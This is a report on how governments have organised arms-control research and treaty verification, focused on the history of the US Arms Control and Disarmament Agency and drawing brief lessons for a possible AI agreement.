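# Designing a government agency to research arms control and verify treaties, with lessons for AI agreements

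## What these agencies do and the forms they have taken

Arms control agreements between states limit, reduce or ban weapons. A government that wants one needs people who know what can be checked, people who can go and check it, and someone with the standing to say whether the other side is cheating. Governments have put these people in different kinds of organizations. The United States had many of them in a separate agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), from 1961 to 1999, and then moved the work into the State Department. Military inspection services, laboratories that design nuclear weapons, research units in foreign ministries and offices that deal with chemical companies have also done parts of the work.

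### What checking an agreement involves

Suppose two rival states agree that each may keep 200 long-range missiles, spread over ten named bases. Each first gives the other a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds, listing the number of missiles at each base and every missile's serial number. Each can then check the other's declaration using its national technical means, a state's own remote methods of monitoring others. For missiles these are mostly satellites, and for nuclear tests they include seismic stations. The declaration can also be checked through on-site inspection, a visit by inspectors from the other party or an international body to a place the agreement covers. Here the inspectors would walk round a base and compare the missiles with the list.

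All of this is monitoring, the collection of evidence about what a party is doing. Verification is the whole process, from collecting the data to reaching a judgement, which is often the hardest step. Suppose inspectors find 23 missiles at a base where the state declared 20. The three extra missiles may be on their way to destruction, a clerk may have made a mistake, or the state may be building a hidden reserve. A government that formally adopts one of these explanations has made a compliance judgement, a finding that another party (or the government itself) is or is not meeting its obligations.

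*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that perfect verification is neither achievable nor necessary. A system should have a reasonable chance of detecting a "militarily significant" violation early enough for the other side to respond. Three missiles on top of 200 would probably not be significant, while a hundred easily would, though the handbook adds that the answer depends on how much the parties already distrust each other. A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit because a single sighting proves a violation, so nobody needs to count missiles. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban intermediate-range missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

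The real missile treaties added these tools one at a time, as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes. The first American-Soviet limits on missile launchers, in 1972, were verified by national technical means alone. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections, and the START I treaty of 1991 came with a 74-page protocol on how to conduct them. By then the parties regularly exchanged data on every missile and launcher under the treaty, tracked each item from its entry into the accounts until its elimination, and checked a sample of the entries through short-notice visits. New START, the last treaty in this line, had expired by April 2026 with no successor.

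### Six jobs

Research comes first, often years before there is a treaty to verify. In the missile example, researchers have to find out whether a satellite can tell a permitted missile from a forbidden one of similar size, and how many inspections a year would give a decent chance of catching a hidden reserve. Some problems are much harder. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked between 1996 and 2002 on equipment to confirm that a container held weapons-grade material without showing the inspector anything secret about it.

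These agencies support negotiators by telling them during talks which proposals would work and what each would expose at home. Inspection rights are normally reciprocal, so a country that demands access to every rival base must accept the same access to its own. Disagreement over inspections can change what a treaty covers. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed ending all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty they signed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but left underground testing legal.

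Inspecting abroad is more like running an expedition than doing research, because it takes linguists, equipment, transport and people willing to stay. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the INF Treaty, watching every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

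These agencies also host foreign inspectors at home, such as the Soviet team in Utah. Each foreign team needs escorts, officials of the inspected state who give the visitors the access they are entitled to and protect everything else. Much of an escort's work is managed access, which means applying agreed limits on what inspectors see. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers during the visit.

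Carrying out the treaty domestically is a small task when the armed forces own all the missiles and can follow orders. The task is larger when private companies own what the treaty covers. An office then has to find the companies, collect their declarations, issue licences and make sure the law obliges them to let inspectors in. This office is usually called a national authority.

The last of the six tasks is judging compliance, which uses intelligence reports and legal advice as well as inspection results. It is the most political of the six because a finding of violation can end a treaty. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the joint commission set up for such disputes failed to resolve them.

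Few treaties require all six jobs on a full scale. The 1972 agreements, for example, provided for no visits to bases. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using measures such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored highest, at about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which never acquired a verification protocol, scored about 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but the spread is wide. They attribute much of it to politics, particularly whether both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand rigour, more than to the danger of the weapon. A government therefore cannot know how many inspectors it will need until negotiations are well advanced, but it needs researchers and negotiating support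 before then.

### Where governments have put the work

The table gives one real example of each organisational form. The last column lists only the main jobs.

| Form | Example | Parent body | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | ACDA (1961–1999) | None; an independent agency of the US government | Research; support to negotiators; a share in judging compliance |
| Foreign-ministry bureau | Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (as of 2023) | US State Department | Support to negotiators; preparing compliance judgements |
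| Military inspection service | On-Site Inspection Agency (1988–1998) | US Department of Defense | Inspecting abroad; hosting inspectors at home |
| Weapons laboratory | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | US Department of Energy | Research; technical support to negotiators |
| Statutory national authority | UK National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention | UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Carrying out the treaty domestically; hosting inspectors at home |
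| Research unit in a foreign ministry | Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit | UK Foreign Office | Research; support to negotiators |

No body in the table does all six jobs, and a government can use several of the forms at once. For ten years the United States ran ACDA, the On-Site Inspection Agency and the Livermore laboratory at the same time. A government founding a new body is mostly deciding how to divide the jobs among several offices, some of which it already has.

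An agency's parent body tends to depend on the agency's work. Livermore designs warheads, and its staff have used what they know to develop detectors for verification and to describe how the United States monitored Russian uranium taken from weapons. The British national authority sits in an energy ministry, separate from the diplomats, and works mostly with companies and universities. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

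### National bodies and the international inspectorates

Two international organisations carry out a large part of the world's inspections. The IAEA, in Vienna, runs safeguards, the checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both depend on national authorities to collect data and file declarations, which international inspectors then check. The IAEA's *Safeguards*, a bulletin issue that is now some years old, counts about 870 people in the safeguards department and a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. The headline figure in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* is higher. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states and kept nearly 1,400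 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The OPCW is much smaller, with roughly 100 inspectors according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and 210 inspections under the convention's article on the chemical industry. The number of these inspections is due to rise in 2027 to 241, the yearly norm before the pandemic.

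A government that belongs to such an organisation still needs its own experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that in two-party treaties the states inspect each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution in only 47% of cases. UNIDIR notes that even where an inspectorate exists, many states want to be able to verify others' compliance to their own satisfaction, especially if they already have the satellites and sensors.

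The inspectorates also depend on national programmes for their tools. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new instruments and methods depend heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind contributions. Twenty-three states and the European Commission run support programmes for this purpose. A country that closes its own verification research is therefore likely to weaken the IAEA as well, at a time when the head of the agency's safeguards department calls the operating environment more financially strained than ever (reported in Madden, *Viewpoint*, 2026).

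Access is the other weak point, and money cannot fix it. The IAEA stopped all its in-field verification in Iran in February 2026, according to its director general's June statement to the agency's governing board (IAEA 2026). Governments with their own satellites and intelligence services still had some information.

### The choices a designer faces

Some arms control specialists, including Andersson Sundén and colleagues, now argue that an AI treaty among many states would need its own inspectorate, which has revived the question of how to build one. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so governments would need staff who can judge what an AI system can do. They would have to compete for these staff with companies that may pay senior engineers several times an international inspector's salary.

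For missiles, chemicals or AI, the main choices follow in roughly this order:

1. Whom the head of the body reports to. An agency whose head answers to the president or prime minister can disagree with the foreign ministry in a way that a bureau inside the ministry cannot.
2. How the government funds research, and whether the money belongs to the new body or to laboratories with other priorities.
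3. Who inspects abroad, and who escorts foreign inspectors at home. The same people can do both, as they did in the On-Site Inspection Agency.
4. How the government reaches private companies, which takes a law and an office to apply it.
5. Who judges compliance. This comes last because the judge works with evidence that all the other parts of the system supply, and because a judge who also negotiates the treaties, or runs the inspections, has an interest in the answer.

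## Making the agency independent of the foreign ministry

Between 1955 and 1961 the United States ran its disarmament policy from the White House, then from the State Department, and finally from ACDA. The first two arrangements explain much about how Congress designed ACDA.

### Two earlier arrangements

In March 1955 President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen as his special assistant for disarmament. Stassen's staff wrote broad studies, which became American policy once the National Security Council had concurred and the President had approved them, according to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Disarmament (Harold Stassen)* (1998). Stassen also dealt directly with Soviet diplomats, which brought him into conflict with John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State. Time reported that Stassen had promised to consult the Western allies before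 making specific proposals to the Soviet Union, but had then opened private talks with the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin. The allies complained, and Dulles called Stassen in. In September 1957 Dulles warned Eisenhower, in a *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President*, that seeking an agreement this way would "dangerously breach our relations with our Western Allies" and might produce nothing. He added that Stassen thought their difference was perhaps irreconcilable. Stassen left in February 1958, and his functions moved to the State Department.

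Thomas Graham, for many years ACDA's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that the White House arrangement "had not worked well", and he blames the conflict with Dulles (*A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, 2008). John Holum, ACDA's last director, argues more generally in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that presidents are too busy to give any adviser regular access, and that a small White House office cannot direct the staff and budget of a cabinet department. Both explanations seem right. Stassen formally had the President's authority, but the ambassadors who had to calm the allies worked for Dulles.

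The next attempt instead put the agency inside the State Department. In late 1959 Eisenhower asked the department to study the problem. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, proposed a policy office close to the President, with the State Department keeping sole charge of negotiations. The new Secretary of State, Christian Herter, wanted both in his department. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he persuaded Eisenhower with the Defense Department's support. In September 1960 the State Department announced a US Disarmament Administration that reported to the Secretary.

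The Disarmament Administration lasted a year. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA from 1961 to 1963, calls it effectively a bureau of the State Department and a political response to John F. Kennedy's charge that Eisenhower had neglected arms control, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. After Kennedy won the election, John McCloy, a prominent Republican who had been High Commissioner in postwar Germany, became its head, according to ADST's *Stopping the Madness through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016), a collection of diplomats' oral histories. McCloy then sponsored the law that replaced it. He told the Senate, in Graham's paraphrase, that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". The agency was too new to have much of a record, and the objection was to its place within the department.

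### What Congress set up in 1961

Kennedy signed the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* on 26 September 1961. In section 2, Congress created "a new agency of peace" to work toward eventual world disarmament, but required its policy to be consistent with national security policy as a whole. Congress gave the agency four functions: research, the preparation and management of negotiations, public information, and American participation in any inspection systems that future treaties might create.

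Section 31 required the director to ensure "the acquisition of a fund of theoretical and practical knowledge concerning disarmament". It lists thirteen subjects, including methods of detecting nuclear tests, estimates of other countries' arms spending from their budgets, and the training of people to staff inspection systems. The director could pay outside institutions for this work and was to coordinate related research by other departments. Congress came closer to removing this power than any other. On 8 September Senator Barry Goldwater moved to remove the agency's authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies on disarmament, and lost by 43 votes to 46, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961), a page in a database of congressional votes.

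Opponents objected partly to the kind of people such an agency might attract. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, warned Congress of "a sort of bureau of beatniks", in testimony quoted in Michael Krepon's *ACDA*. Krepon, who worked at the agency under President Carter, says that Kennedy's people deliberately made it look Republican to reassure such critics. McCloy and the first two directors, William Foster and Gerard Smith, were all Republicans, and Lovett himself joined the agency's advisory committee.

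The reporting line was a compromise, and the director had less legal independence than the agency's later reputation suggests. Section 22 made the director the principal adviser on arms control to both the Secretary of State and the President. In *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, the legal scholar David Koplow explains that this "dual hat" was meant to let the director speak independently in the most senior debates without straying too far from the Secretary's leadership in diplomacy. But the same section placed the director's main responsibilities "under the direction of the Secretary of State", and section 34 did the same for negotiations, leaving only the research under the President's direction.

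Section 35 allowed the President to set up procedures for hearing the director's recommendations when consultation could not settle a disagreement with another agency on a major matter. The section named the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency, but not the State Department, which was covered, if at all, by the phrase "other affected Government agencies". The Act also encouraged ACDA to rely on State for administrative services.

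According to Graham, the Senate bill would have created an independent arms control agency within the State Department, but the House version prevailed. Senator Edmund Muskie, welcoming the Senate bill in the Congressional Record, described an agency "under the direction of the Secretary of State". The final Act kept those words, even though it did not place the agency within the department. In 1975 Congress slightly reduced the Secretary's control with an amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code (2010), that gave the agency its authority under the direction of the President as well as the Secretary.

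The agency was always small. Congress authorised $10 million for it in 1961. Describing the agency's early weaknesses, Thomas Halsted, ACDA's director of public affairs from 1977 to 1981, puts its staff at fewer than 200 and its budget at less than $10 million. In *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?*, he recalls that its friends in Congress liked to point out that the Pentagon spent more than five times as much on marching bands. Koplow says the agency usually had 200 to 300 people. The permanent staff was again below 200 in 1989, and about 200 people moved to the State Department in 1999. The annual budget had reached $61.2 million by 1995, but most of that growth was inflation, since consumer prices had risen about fivefold since 1961.

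### Why a foreign ministry might drop the subject

The main argument for independence is that a foreign ministry's primary job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often means annoying them. Graham's examples are pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme and accusing Russia of breaking a treaty. The bureau responsible for the country in question will usually object. It can point to an immediate quarrel, while the benefit of having one fewer nuclear state is years away and hard to demonstrate. Graham claims that the State Department mostly puts short-term relations first in these disputes.

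That alone would not justify a separate agency, because relations with Pakistan may sometimes matter more. The argument also depends on who gets to make the choice. Dean Rust, who spent about 25 years at ACDA before moving with it to the State Department, told ADST that if the Secretary of State sides with a regional bureau against the arms control staff, the issue goes no further. While ACDA existed, it could still take the issue to the President. Holum adds that the Defense Department and the armed forces have strong reasons to dislike limits on American weapons. In his view, ACDA's participation in policy discussions was a way of balancing them.

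Another argument for independence was expertise. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State and the official who stood to lose most, testified that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems that were in many respects outside his department's formal concerns. Goodby says that ACDA recruited a first-class team of scientists, which the State Department did not have.

Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva from 1990 to 1997, told ADST that whether the agency should be independent was "a close call". He saw the appeal of a single chain of command, which would have spared officials many low-level battles between departments. He eventually favoured an independent ACDA because he thought somebody should speak for arms control separately from relations with France or China. He said he reached this conclusion at about the time the agency was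 dissolved.

### Two treaties of the 1960s

The best test of the argument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In the early and mid-1960s, influential parts of the State Department were committed to a different project, the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members would run together. It was meant partly to keep West Germany from wanting its own nuclear weapons, so its supporters could also claim to be preventing proliferation.

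The two projects conflicted because Moscow saw the fleet as a way of giving Germans access to nuclear weapons. Goodby cites a State Department exchange from August 1964 in which ACDA officials pointed out that American support for the fleet was blocking the NPT. Llewellyn Thompson, one of the department's leading Soviet specialists, answered that assuring Moscow that the fleet would not gain control over nuclear use "would damage important U.S. interests", mostly concerning Germany. This is very close to what the theory predicts, since the department was putting an ally's feelings ahead of a treaty with an adversary. ACDA kept pressing. President Johnson eventually went ahead with the treaty over the objections of major allies, and the fleet was never built.

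Graham says that ACDA argued for the NPT almost alone within the government, and that the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. Holum, in *Looking Back*, and Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of ACDA, give similar accounts. All three had worked for the agency, which is a reason to discount their accounts somewhat. Views within the State Department were also less uniform than they imply. In 1963 Rusk had personally pursued a declaration by the nuclear powers against spreading nuclear weapons, and Goodby traces the NPT back to that interest. Graham also credits Rusk with supporting ACDA in these years. The NPT is therefore good evidence that State's bureaus would have given other goals priority over the treaty, and that a separate agency kept it available as an option until a president chose it. It is weaker evidence that the agency could have prevailed against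 a hostile Secretary.

The history of the 1963 test ban is better documented. In the summer of 1962, ACDA staff drafted two treaties, one that banned all nuclear tests and one that exempted underground tests. The American and British delegations presented both in August, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected them. The following spring, Rusk preferred his declaration, Thompson thought that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was too preoccupied with China, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were turning against a test ban. ACDA's director, Foster, still sent the White House a draft letter to Khrushchev, and Kennedy used parts of it in the joint letter that he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent in April. When Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, the text had been ready for almost a year, and negotiators finished in eleven days.

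Goodby thinks the key decisions would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term without ACDA. But his account gives at least as much credit to Kennedy's personal interest and to Macmillan, who wrote and telephoned until he got an answer. Creating ACDA also took most of the test ban's supporters out of the State Department, because the Disarmament Administration's staff moved to the new agency. The move may therefore have caused some of State's later indifference.

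### Cuts, lost posts and hostile directors

Presidents did not have to listen to ACDA, even when it was included in the discussions. Gerard Smith, ACDA's second director, led the American delegation in the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited missile launchers and anti-missile defences. Meanwhile, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating through a private channel that Smith did not know about. Halsted writes that Kissinger took over the talks at the last moment and returned with seriously flawed definitions. Kissinger also overruled ACDA when it wanted to limit missiles with multiple warheads, a decision he later called a mistake.

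ACDA nevertheless suffered because of the agreements. Senator Henry Jackson attacked them, and in 1973 the Nixon White House cut the agency's budget by 30 percent. Nixon's press spokesman, Ron Ziegler, described what remained as "a research and staffing agency". Graham says the new director, Fred Iklé, effectively restored the agency in the mid-1970s. Krepon remembers Iklé as a reliable sceptic of arms control whose arrival, along with that of new analysts, began a split between enthusiasts and opponents inside ACDA. Both accounts can be true, since a director can rebuild an agency's influence while changing the policies it argues for.

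This became a more serious problem under President Reagan. Keeny wrote in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* that ACDA's leaders in those years were as often opponents as advocates of arms control. Krepon says that early in the administration, ACDA usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to prevent agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to make them. The founders had expected the reverse. Goodby, who wants a new agency, lists this kind of capture among the risks and believes it happened to ACDA at times.

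The agency also lost control of the negotiations. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* (1989) describes ACDA as overshadowed by larger departments and mostly providing technical support. State Department officials chaired the committees that prepared for the main missile talks, and often made up half the voting members of such committees. ACDA's offices were inside the State Department building. The foundation observed that most ACDA directors survived policy disputes by allying with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

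By December 1992 the decline was visible enough for the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) to list its symptoms:

- The director had lost political standing, and the most influential arms control advisers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush worked in the State Department.
- Most arms control ambassadors also belonged to State.
- ACDA was beginning to lose the job of coordinating support in Washington for negotiators abroad.
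- Experienced people had left, often for other departments, and the top posts were hard to fill.
- Foreign governments with important business increasingly took it elsewhere.
- The agency could fund much less research than in the 1960s and 1970s, and had little ability to coordinate research across the government.

Some of this was a side effect of success. The Stimson Center noted that expertise in arms control had spread through the executive branch, and Goodby says other departments had set up their own offices partly to compete with ACDA. The agency still did some things better than anyone else. The Stimson Center doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign in January 1993 without ACDA's prodding and technical knowledge. It recommended rebuilding the agency around preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

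### The case for abolition

John Tierney, a special assistant at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, drew the opposite conclusion in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1995), a Heritage Foundation paper. He argued that arms control is one of several ways to protect a country, along with armed strength and missile defence, and that a government should not pay an agency to advocate one of them as the preferred answer. He also noted that Reagan and Bush had negotiated the INF Treaty, both START treaties and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe while ACDA was weak, and he credited Reagan's military build-up with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations. These treaties would take decades to carry out, but Tierney saw too little left to negotiate to justify a separate agency.

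Tierney would have divided ACDA's work among three departments, with State handling negotiations, Defense carrying out treaties, and Energy handling technical nuclear matters. A five-member bipartisan commission with a small staff would have advised the Senate on verification. He could also cite a 1992 finding by the State Department's inspector general that ACDA had "lost ground to other agencies". Hundreds of expert interviews had produced no consensus on what the agency's role should be, or whether it should have one.

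The State Department argued that it would get more done if it gave foreign governments a consistent position, and that two sets of officials working on the same treaty wasted each other's time. James Baker, Secretary of State under Bush, told Goodby in 1992 that he favoured a merger and did not think bureaucratic rivalry had influenced him. President Clinton's Secretaries of State, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, wanted it too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*. Rust regretted the merger but admitted that it had advantages. Human rights and drug control had no separate agencies, and he found that State's country desks listened to him more readily once he was a colleague.

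Senator Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee after the 1994 elections, called ACDA and its mission "Cold War relics" and argued more broadly against waste and duplication. The cost argument was weak in ACDA's case. Congress wanted to save $1.7 billion over four years by reorganising the foreign affairs agencies. Closing ACDA and ending all its work would have saved about $245 million over the same period, and hardly anyone wanted to end all of it.

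Tierney's list of treaties is much harder to answer. Keeny partly conceded the point, writing that Bush and Baker had taken major steps quickly by bypassing the bureaucracy, including ACDA. When a president and a Secretary of State both want a treaty, they evidently do not need a separate agency to get it. In the 1960s, by contrast, Kennedy and Johnson were open to treaties, but most of their senior officials were busy with other things. ACDA also played a part in 1993, while the Clinton administration was still debating whether to keep it. Graham says it was for a long time the only agency arguing for an extended moratorium on nuclear tests, which Clinton then adopted. So the agency seems to have been most useful on subjects that a president might favour but no powerful department had taken up. Its defenders usually claim more than this, but the narrower claim is consistent with the treaties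 of the Reagan and Bush years.

Views of the agency also depended on who was expected to control it. In 1989 the Heritage Foundation wanted to move the arms control functions of one of the State Department's bureaus into ACDA, because it thought State was too eager to please Moscow. Six years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a Democrat had become president, it published Tierney's call to abolish the agency.

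### How much the law mattered

ACDA's statute changed relatively little between the 1960s and the early 1990s, while its influence rose and fell several times, so the law cannot explain most of the variation. *Arms control agency faces uncertain future*, in *Chemical and Engineering News*, observed that the agency's standing had followed the prominence and clout of its director. Graham, who believes in the structure more than most, agrees that effectiveness always depended on the director's relations with the President, the national security adviser and the Secretary of State. Krepon says that ACDA "never felt independent" even under Carter, who wanted arms control and had a well-connected director in Paul Warnke.

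Directors rarely used their best-known legal power, the right to go over the Secretary of State's head to the President. Rust says most of them understood the consequences of opposing the Secretary openly. Their seat in National Security Council meetings probably mattered more. When the council took up an arms control question, the director sat beside the Secretaries of State and Defense and could state a different view as a matter of routine.

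The law did more for the agency's survival than for its influence. A hostile White House could cut ACDA's budget and appoint sceptics, but it could not close the agency without Congress, which for years regarded ACDA as its own creation and defended it. Iklé still had an organisation to rebuild after the cuts of 1973. A statute will probably help an agency survive bad years, but it can't be relied on to give the agency influence in any particular year.

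### The bargain of 1996–97

By 1993 ACDA had less support in Congress, but it still had supporters in the executive branch. When the Clinton administration asked its departments whether to keep the agency, the Energy Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted it independent and stronger. The White House, the CIA and the office of the Joint Chiefs were, in Graham's phrase, benevolently neutral, and only the State Department was opposed.

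In March 1995 Helms announced a plan for legislation to abolish ACDA, the US Information Agency and the Agency for International Development, and to move some of their functions into the State Department. Congress eventually passed a milder bill that required the President to abolish one of the three, and most people assumed he would pick ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill in April 1996, partly because he thought it interfered with his right to manage his own agencies, according to *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (Epstein, Nowels and Hildreth, 1998).

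The Chemical Weapons Convention then gave Helms more leverage. It would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and the administration wanted to be an original party so that it could help shape the verification rules. Helms opposed the convention and had held it in his committee for months. Graham says that the White House told Holum in December 1996 that ACDA's "independent box" had to disappear. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all supported negotiating. All four assistant directors had left by early 1997, and Helms could refuse to act on replacements.

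On 17 April the Senate leadership said it would schedule a debate on the convention. The next day the White House announced that ACDA would merge into the State Department. Epstein and colleagues, writing for Congress's research service, noted that nobody had explicitly linked the two issues and that the timing had been "labeled as a coincidence", but the former officials Rust, Ledogar, Graham and Krepon all describe the two decisions as a trade. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before it took effect. Congress passed the law abolishing ACDA in October 1998, and the merger took place on 1 April 1999, under terms meant to preserve some of the director's independence.

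Someone who cared about arms control might reasonably have accepted this bargain. ACDA had led the American work on the convention, which now binds nearly every country, and no one lost a job in the merger. But the bargain also shows how little protection the agency had left. The administration could give up the agency's independence and lose little, partly because the Secretary of State was happy to take the agency over. Graham recalls that organisations outside government took only limited interest in its fate.

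The 1961 Act had also created a weakness that nobody seems to have worried about at the time. It required Senate confirmation for the director, the deputy and all four assistant directors, so a single committee chairman could leave the agency without leaders. Keeny also blames the Clinton administration for filling the posts slowly. A founding law could reduce this risk by letting career officials run vacant divisions with full authority. It could do much less about Helms's other source of power, the Senate's vote on treaties. An agency that exists to produce treaties will always need that vote, and a senator who dislikes the agency can ask for its abolition in return.

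## Placing the work inside the foreign ministry

Once ACDA's leaders decided to bargain over the merger instead of fighting it, they mainly wanted to keep an independent voice for arms control inside the State Department. They got most of what they asked for. The department has since reorganised the offices involved three times, and very little of the bargain still works.

### The terms of the merger

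The ACDA director's role went to a new State Department official, the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. Graham, one of the negotiators, says ACDA's side considered two rights essential for the Under Secretary. The first was to attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and vote separately from the Secretary of State, so that one dissent would be enough to send a question to the President. The second was to write to the President directly. Holum also wanted the seat at these meetings because an official who attended the final meeting could get arms control staff into the earlier ones, where policy begins to take shape.

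The department's negotiators found the idea "shocking, if not laughable", Holum recalls. He settled it directly with Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, on the drive to and from a White House meeting. She promised to think about it during the meeting, where they happened to take opposite sides. On the way back she said that this had worked well and that they should go ahead. No other official below the Secretary had a right to communicate with the President, so they agreed that the Under Secretary's memo would go through the Secretary, who had to forward it but could attach comments.

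ACDA then asked for a presidential directive. The White House wondered why the President's announcement was not enough, but ACDA wanted terms that would outlast the Clinton administration. After a long debate, Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 65 in June 1998.

| Safeguard | How it was meant to work | Instrument | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat at National Security Council meetings | The Under Secretary attends all meetings on arms control and can disagree with the Secretary | Presidential directive (June 1998) | Lost in practice by 2008 |
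| Memo to the President | The Secretary must forward it and may add comments | Agreement between Albright and Holum, reflected in the title of senior adviser to the President | The title lasted until at least 2019, but by 2013 Holum thought the direct line had withered away |
| Separate verification office | Its staff assess compliance independently of the other bureaus | Reorganisation plan (December 1998), then a law (November 1999) | The law is still in force, but the office is no longer separate |
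| Protected expert careers | Every ACDA employee gets a position, with no layoffs | Reorganisation plan | Staff kept their jobs in 1999, but many experts left after 2005 |

ACDA also gained some influence over the interagency process. State took over the chair of the working groups on non-proliferation. The National Security Council staff kept the chair on arms control, but had to call a meeting whenever State asked for one. But ACDA's general counsel became an associate in State's legal office instead of running a separate one. State's European bureau also kept the talks on adapting the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, because they were closely tied to NATO enlargement. It promised only a review in 1999.

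Some of these instruments were weaker than others. A directive lasts only as long as presidents want it to. FAS's summary of this one, *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1998), specifies that the Under Secretary would attend "at the discretion of the President". The State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report* (1998) promised a specific position for every employee who moved, but no career path afterwards. Graham believed that State could not change the plan without new legislation, but the department changed it by notifying Congress and waiting.

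Only the verification post got a detailed law of its own. ACDA had run a separate verification bureau for 16 years and wanted to keep it, but State would agree only to an office attached to the Under Secretary. Congress then required the Secretary to designate an Assistant Secretary for Verification and Compliance. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance*, this official takes part in nearly all interagency groups whose work bears on verification. Anyone who excludes the Assistant Secretary on security grounds must tell Congress in writing.

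Holum expected the merger to bring some loss of independence. In a briefing the day before it took effect, he said that ACDA had tended to express an independent view by reflex, but that an under secretary would do so only on important issues because opposing the Secretary was "a bigger step now" (USIS Washington File, *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31*, 1999). Critics were more pessimistic, and in 1997 they doubted that an under secretary could keep such a role for very long (Arms Control Association, *Clinton Announces Reorganization Plan, ACDA To Lose Independent Status*).

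### The reorganisation of 2005–06

The new arrangement ran for 20 months under Clinton before President George W. Bush took office and appointed John Bolton as Under Secretary. Bolton distrusted arms control treaties in general. In 2004 the State Department's web page *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* still listed one safeguard, his right to reach the President through the Secretary. But that right came with the post, which was now held by someone who wanted fewer treaties. ACDA had survived hostile directors, but Graham thinks an independent voice is much harder to restore once a department has absorbed it.

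In May and June 2004, the State Department's inspector general inspected the three main bureaus, which handled arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The inspectors found unclear lines of authority and unproductive competition. They also found that the nonproliferation staff had too much work, while some of the arms control staff were embarrassed by how little they had. They recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau.

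Critics accepted most of the symptoms but disputed the cause. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, the other two bureaus had been encroaching on the nonproliferation bureau's work with Bolton's encouragement. At one NPT meeting in 2004, three assistant secretaries, an under secretary and an ambassador all delivered American statements. Holum called the problems "self-inflicted wounds". According to the Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved*, he and Albright wrote to legislators that losing the ability ever to do arms control was worse than giving it less attention. They had a good point. Inspectors cannot easily tell in two months whether an office is unnecessary or only out of favour, because an arms control bureau's workload depends heavily on what the president wants.

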